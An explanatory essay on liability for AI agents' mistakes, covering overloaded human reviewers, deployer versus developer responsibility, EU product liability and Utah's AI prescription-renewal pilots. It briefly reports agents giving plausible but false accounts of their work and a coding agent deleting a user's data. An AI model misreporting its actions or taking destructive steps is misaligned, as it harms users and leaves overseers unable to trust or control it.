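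The argument for the kernel's rule is that the person who approves a change has the last chance to stop it, and will read more carefully if they expect to answer for a mistake. The rule also gives everyone else a named person to ask, which matters when an agent can produce a plausible but false account of what it did.

This works for the kernel because contributors control how much they submit, so a volunteer who has time to read only 200 lines can send only 200. Employees often don't have that choice. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, each reviewer got about twice as many pull requests. The developer in the photo case could have spent an hour on each change, but then she would have approved eight a day instead of 30, and her manager might have replaced her with someone faster.

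The problem is worse when thousands of prescriptions go out under one physician's name. Suppose a system sends 10,000 renewals a month this way, and physicians read 10% of them. If one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, ten patients a month get a harmful renewal, and on average no physician reads nine of those ten. Holding the named physician responsible for those nine would be a good reason for the physician to quit, and it wouldn't give them a way to protect the patients. Reading all 10,000 at two minutes each would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs.

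People have long signed for work they haven't checked closely, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out about doctors who approve refills from a queue. That is a weak argument for extending the practice to agents' work. A signature was already an unreliable guide to who had examined a decision, and agents can make the number of signatures grow much faster than the time people have to think about them.

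It seems fair to hold people who approve an agent's work responsible for the checks they had the time and information to make. By that standard, a developer would be at fault if she ignored a failed test, but less so if she missed a subtle error in the thirtieth change she reviewed that day.

### Should the organization or the developer answer?

The organization that deploys an agent controls most of the factors that the approver doesn't. It sets the workload, decides which systems the agent can reach and chooses whether a triage rating leads straight to a booking. It also gets most of the savings. If it had to pay for mistakes, it would have a reason to compare those savings with the cost of better review.

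But a small organization may be unable to tell how good its system is. It would need to see about 430 emergencies to tell a 10% miss rate from a 5% one. If requests come in at the same rate as at Sutton Coldfield and 1% are emergencies, a practice with 10,000 patients would take almost five years to see that many. By then the maker would probably have changed the system several times. The practice can check that it has set the system up properly and investigate complaints, but it has to trust the maker about the error rate.

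The developer is in a much better position than a practice to know the error rate. A company whose triage system serves millions of patients can combine data from hundreds of practices, notice a pattern of errors that no single practice could see, and fix it everywhere at once. This is the best argument for the EU's approach of making manufacturers liable even if they were not careless. A manufacturer can also spread the cost of rare injuries across all its customers, so that the injured patient does not bear it alone.

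Developers of general-purpose agents have less control over how people use them. The vendor of a coding agent can't know that a customer has left the password to its live database in a file, as seems to have happened at PocketOS. If the vendor had to pay for every loss that this kind of mistake led to, it would either charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones or forbid useful tasks.

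Vendors control their products' defaults. Replit made separate test databases automatic only after its agent had deleted Lemkin's data. A vendor could reasonably answer for damage that a safer default would have prevented, and the customer for damage that resulted from switching off a safe default.

An agent may also have several developers. Cursor's agent at PocketOS ran on a model from Anthropic, so a fault could lie in the model, in Cursor's software or in how the two worked together. The customer can't easily tell which. The practical solution is to let an injured person claim from one company and leave that company to recover its costs from the others. The Directive does much of this by allowing claims against either the maker of a product or the maker of a defective component in it. However, the company may struggle to recover those costs, because contracts between companies can still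 leave the smallest of them to pay.

On balance, the organization that deploys an agent should usually be the first to compensate people the agent harms, because those people can identify it and it chose to rely on the agent. It should then be able to recover the money from the developer if the product was defective. The man with the heart attack would claim against the clinic, which could recover from the developer if the system's questions were inadequate, but not if the clinic had turned off an emergency warning. This arrangement would fail if vendors' terms capped what the clinic could recover at a year's fees.

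Utah's pilots will provide little evidence about how to divide responsibility in this way. Doctronic develops the system, runs the service and employs the physicians who review it, so a patient has one company to pursue. Disputes will be harder to settle when a clinic buys a system that one company built on another company's model, and asks its own overworked doctors to approve the results.

### Questions without a legal answer

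The doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for the harm it causes. Mello, quoted in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), said in June that courts had not worked out whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The early phases of the pilots may produce few such cases, because a physician approves each prescription and a claim against that physician could proceed much as it would against any other doctor.

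Once physicians stop approving each prescription, a court would have to decide what standard applies to the system. It could compare the system with a competent physician, as Doctronic's insurance policy does, or ask whether it was a defective product. A system that asked all the usual questions but missed a rare complication might meet the physician's standard and still be a defective product.

The physician who wrote the original prescription could also face questions. In Drug Topics (2026), a critic of the pilot points out that this physician won't know about a renewal unless they look for it. If a patient stays on a drug for another year and suffers kidney damage, the company might argue that the physician should have been monitoring the treatment, and the physician might reply that nobody told them it had continued.

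Prescriptions can cross state lines too. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, Quarles asks whether a pharmacy in another state may fill a renewal that an AI system issued under Utah's policy, and whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI. Oregon already prohibits any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. An Idaho pharmacist who received such a renewal would see a physician's name on it but might not know whether Idaho law recognizes renewals issued this way.

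Insurers may settle some of these questions in practice before judges do. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the malpractice cover in Doctronic's pilot could influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. An insurer has to price the risk, so it could require humans to review a minimum share of the agent's decisions, or refuse to cover blood thinners. A company that wanted affordable cover would have to accept those terms.
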